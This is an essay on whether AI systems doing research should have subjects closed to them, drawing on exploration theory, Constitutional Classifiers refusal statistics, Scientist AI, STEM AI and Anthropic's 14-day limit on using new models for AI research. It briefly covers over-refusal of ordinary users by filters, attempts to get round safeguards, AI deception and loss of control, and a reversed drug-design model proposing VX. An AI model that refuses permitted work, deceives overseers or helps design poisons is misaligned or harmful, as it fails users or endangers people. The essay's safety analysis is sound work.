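Research draws on a wide range of ideas, so an AI that does research will run into a closed subject more often than one that answers routine questions. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent must try everything, including things that could destroy it, to be sure of eventually behaving as well as possible in whatever world it is in. An agent that closes any subject to itself gives up that assurance.

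### An agent that must try everything

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their agent cannot restart. At each step it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The probabilities of these observations and rewards can follow any rule a computer could calculate.

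Let V(h) be the average reward the agent can expect from now on after a history h, with later rewards counting for less. Let V*(h) be the most that any agent could expect from the same point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such world, it is certain (with probability 1) that

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as time goes on. This is a modest standard. An agent that has fallen down a well meets it by doing as well as anyone could at the bottom of a well.

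Suppose a laboratory has a red button that an agent has pressed nine times without any benefit and never presses again. Nothing the agent has seen rules out a world that is identical except that the tenth press brings the maximum reward forever. In that world, the agent would miss the maximum reward at every later step, so it is not optimal in every world. The same argument applies to every later press, so an agent with the guarantee has to keep pressing the button forever. It also has to keep trying every longer course of action that a program could specify.

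If each press has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 presses and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. In general, Cohen and colleagues proved that any event will either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. They call the second outcome incapacitation when the event is the agent's own destruction, because an agent in the real world that has no means of destroying itself can't do much else.

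The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximum rewards forever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. A slightly weaker result holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

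An agent that refuses some experiments can survive, but it loses the guarantee. This happens even to AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world and maximizes its expected reward. In a simplified example, a safe action always pays 0.5. Another action pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a one in two chance that this action will never pay and a one in four chance that it pays from the start. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Never trying the action is worth 0.5, and trying it once at the start is worth

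0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent explores. Suppose it also tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the action will ever pay is now one in 103, and another try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

The agent never tries the action again. If the action begins to produce reward at step 1,000, the agent will get half the reward it could have had from then on, even though it reasoned perfectly.

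I think this result helps the case for limits more than it hurts it. Every agent that lasts in a dangerous world has left something untried, so an AI isn't defective just because it leaves a subject alone. The guarantee also covers absurd worlds, such as one where pressing a button ten times brings paradise, so losing the guarantee may matter very little in the actual world. But nobody can tell how valuable a closed subject would have been without investigating it.

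Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee that, like the boxed agent BoMAI, leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. They proved that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and hands control to the mentor less and less often. In a small simulated world with dangers and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the agents that try everything.

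A mentor could instead just veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues would prefer this if the mentor could recognise every danger. But a person might not see that a long, unfamiliar procedure is dangerous, and would also be unlikely to think of it. A scientific AI built like Mentee would therefore be about as safe as the scientists who chose its experiments, and would not be guaranteed to find anything they would never have tried.

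### Hot springs and nerve agents

A designer who closes a field of science can't easily predict which other fields will suffer. In the 1960s, biologists studying the hot springs of Yellowstone found a bacterium that lives in near-boiling water. Closing off research on hot-spring microbes in 1966 would have seemed a very small loss. Two decades later, one of the bacterium's heat-resistant enzymes made it practical to copy DNA by repeated heating and cooling, a method now routine in medicine and criminal investigations.

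Suppose a closed field holds 2% of scientific results, and a project needs ten results from anywhere in science. If the ten were chosen at random, the chance that at least one came from the closed field would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Real projects draw mostly on neighbouring fields, so the closure would harm projects near the closed field more and distant ones less. This fits the experiments with filtered training data, in which models did worse mainly on the filtered subject. However, those experiments tested what models knew, not whether they could still make discoveries.

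People often need dangerous knowledge to protect themselves. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that the abilities that speed up drug discovery can also make it cheaper and easier to develop dangerous viruses. Likewise, AI models can now find critical software vulnerabilities at scale, which helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at a small drug company showed how close designing medicines can be to designing poisons. The company's software designed new molecules and gave toxic ones lower scores. When they reversed that part of the scoring to favor toxic molecules, the software proposed 40,000 of them in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. A designer could prevent this by removing all information about toxicity from the software, but it would then include poisons among the medicines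 it proposed.

### Refusals

Developers have mostly left such knowledge in their models and tried to stop the models from giving it to the wrong people. This corresponds to *not saying* in the football score example. The restriction hurts users who have a good reason to ask.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers added filters to a Claude model to block questions and answers about weapons, mainly chemical ones. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. But the filters also raised the refusal rate for users' ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. A successor to this system, published in January 2026, refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

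These small averages include everyone who wanted a recipe or help with an email. If one conversation in 50 was about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on those, the first system would have turned away 19% of them and the second 2.5%. A developer would have to count refusals among working chemists and biologists to measure how much the filters hinder science.

One remedy is to relax the filters for people who can show that they need the information. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, does this for security professionals who verify their identity. This is easier with a filter than with a model that never learned the subject, because if the model never learned it, the developer has to keep a second model for vetted users. Vetting favours people with a recognised employer over students and independent researchers, and it adds the risk that an attacker will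 steal a vetted user's account.

Inadequate filters can also delay the release of a whole model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches. While the pause lasts, historians and virologists alike have to wait for the new model.

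### Scientist AI

Developers can make a scientific AI safer without closing subjects to it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors trace the danger of an AI agent to the actions it can take, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Training an AI on a single field reduces its intelligence. Their design, Scientist AI, instead restricts its actions and its pursuit of goals. It may study anything, including how people deceive one another, but all it does is answer questions with probabilities.

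Such a system could still help plan research. It would predict the possible results of each experiment and how much they would reveal, and scientists would choose which experiment to run.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has since worked out the safety argument in more detail. If someone writes on a website that a drug works, the training data records only that this person wrote it. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations are recorded as facts. The system then has to estimate the probability that the drug works, which is one possible explanation for what the person wrote. It should therefore treat people's goals and tricks as things to explain rather than copy.

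Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The system may predict that a forecast of a bank's collapse would start a run on the bank, but its training gives it no incentive to cause the run or prevent it.

When someone asks a question, the same system estimates how much answering would increase the probability of a specified harm compared with not answering. If the increase is too large, it gives no prediction.

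Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system, meaning one whose answers would still cause too much harm after this check:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

They group all possible systems by their scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe requires many coordinated errors. For example, if a plot succeeds only when the system underestimates the danger on 40 separate questions, with an even chance of doing so on each, R is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If training made dangerous systems up to 1,000 times as common, the limit would still be about one in a billion.

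The formula is only as accurate as the values put into it. Errors in a real network are unlikely to be independent, since one mistaken idea about viruses could affect all 40 answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm, but nobody has measured either quantity in a working system. They give requirements for labelling the training data but not a finished method. The system can recognise a danger only if its data contain enough evidence of it.

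A more basic difficulty is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent. A program could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what a clever agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and report back what happened. Bengio and his co-authors described this possibility themselves in 2025, and also that somebody could use the system to design biological weapons. They propose having the system check each question and answer for danger, but add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. The 2026 proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

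The check also brings back some of the loss to science that the design was meant to avoid. Scientist AI can reason about how a virus spreads, but if it rates an answer as too dangerous, a vaccine researcher gets no more from it than from a model with a filter. It can still assess each question separately, using all the information it has, so it should turn away fewer people by mistake than a filter would.

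Scientist AI may be more useful as a supervisor than as a scientist. *AI Safety* (2026) places it inside a larger system in which an agent might propose, for instance, installing a software patch. Scientist AI would forecast the consequences, and independent checks and operational controls would cover what it missed. This arrangement gives up less speed because the agent would do the work, but it brings back the kind of system Bengio wanted to avoid.

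### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the opposite approach in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). His "STEM AI" would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use tools for inspecting the network to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. It could pursue its task as an agent does, but it would have learned too little about people to deceive them well. Hubinger took this reason for keeping an AI from modeling people from Kumar and Garrabrant.

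Hubinger saw that closing the subject might not be enough, because an AI that thinks only about engineering might still build another AI that thinks about everything. Tools for reading the AI's thoughts would have to detect that too, and they aren't yet reliable enough to do so in large networks. He also considered the lost usefulness a serious drawback, because many of the most valuable jobs for an AI involve people. This is true even in science. A drug trial, for example, depends on whether patients take their pills and report side effects honestly.

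If the goal is to prevent misuse, STEM AI closes the wrong subjects. It could still master virology, explosives and computer security, which are all science or engineering, but it couldn't tell from a person's manner that they were planning an attack. A developer could also remove those fields, but would then lose the medicines and software repairs that depend on them. Scientist AI handles this problem better because it can take into account how an answer is likely to be used.

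STEM AI's main advantage is that it doesn't require a proof about what training will produce. If the system really knows nothing about people, it can't manipulate them, whatever goals it has. But developers still train their leading models on human text and have shown little interest in giving it up for this advantage.

### Fourteen days

A developer that closes a field loses customers and slows its own research, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer system. If a rival leaves the field open, the rival gets those customers, and the public may not benefit at all because anyone looking for the dangerous knowledge can also go to the rival.

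Anthropic put a limit of this kind on itself in November 2026. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the rule an experiment and said the period might grow longer. During the wait, the new model can do other work, and older models can still help with AI research.

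This limit applies regardless of the model's knowledge or goals. The model may understand AI research very well, but the company doesn't give it that work until two weeks have passed. The rule is much simpler than an epistemic exclusion, and it is no harder to state for a more capable model. People still have to enforce it and decide which research counts as improving future models.

A small calculation shows why a fixed wait can act as a speed limit. Suppose AI ability x grows at a rate proportional to the ability of the models that are doing the research. With a wait of 14 days, those are the models of two weeks ago:

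dx/dt = k × x(t − 14).

Without the two-week wait, ability grows at a rate k. With it, growth settles at a lower rate r, where r = k × e^(−14r). If k is 1% a day, r is about 0.88%, so the wait slows growth by 12%. If k is 5% a day, r is about 3.2%, and the wait slows growth by 36%. The wait therefore has little effect while AI contributes slowly to its own improvement, but a much larger one if that process speeds up.

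Anthropic's wait is only days old, and no one has yet measured its effect on research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. In the same model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are central estimates within wide ranges, and that the estimates for the longer wait generously assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

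Anthropic announced a second delay at the same time, for a different purpose. It postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company move staff into security work and find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

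*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project calculated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because six weeks is a long time to go without a new product, but research continues during the delay, so much of the progress isn't lost. By the same calculation, the two-week wait would slow dangerous capabilities more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps up the wait.

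Competition is probably part of the reason the wait is 14 days and not 60. The Straits Times attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' wish for new models. Constantin reports that, the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's plans. Its shares were up about 8% early that day, though share prices move for many reasons.

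A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to go much further alone. The commenter's illustration was that things might have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. Suppose a limit would raise the first figure to 85% but would cost Anthropic its lead with probability p. The limit is worth having if

0.85 × (1 − p) + 0.60 × p > 0.80,

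which is true as long as p is below one in five. A wait of two weeks easily passes this test if rivals are months behind, and a ban on using AI for AI research at all almost certainly fails it. The sum depends on the company's belief that it is the safer developer, however, and its rivals may believe the same of themselves.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can recover part of what it loses through such limits. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up everyone else.

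A law that bound every American developer would remove most of the penalty for going first. Amodei wants Congress to require the 60-to-90-day wait and to let a government agency lengthen it. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects such a slowdown would also need an agreement with China.
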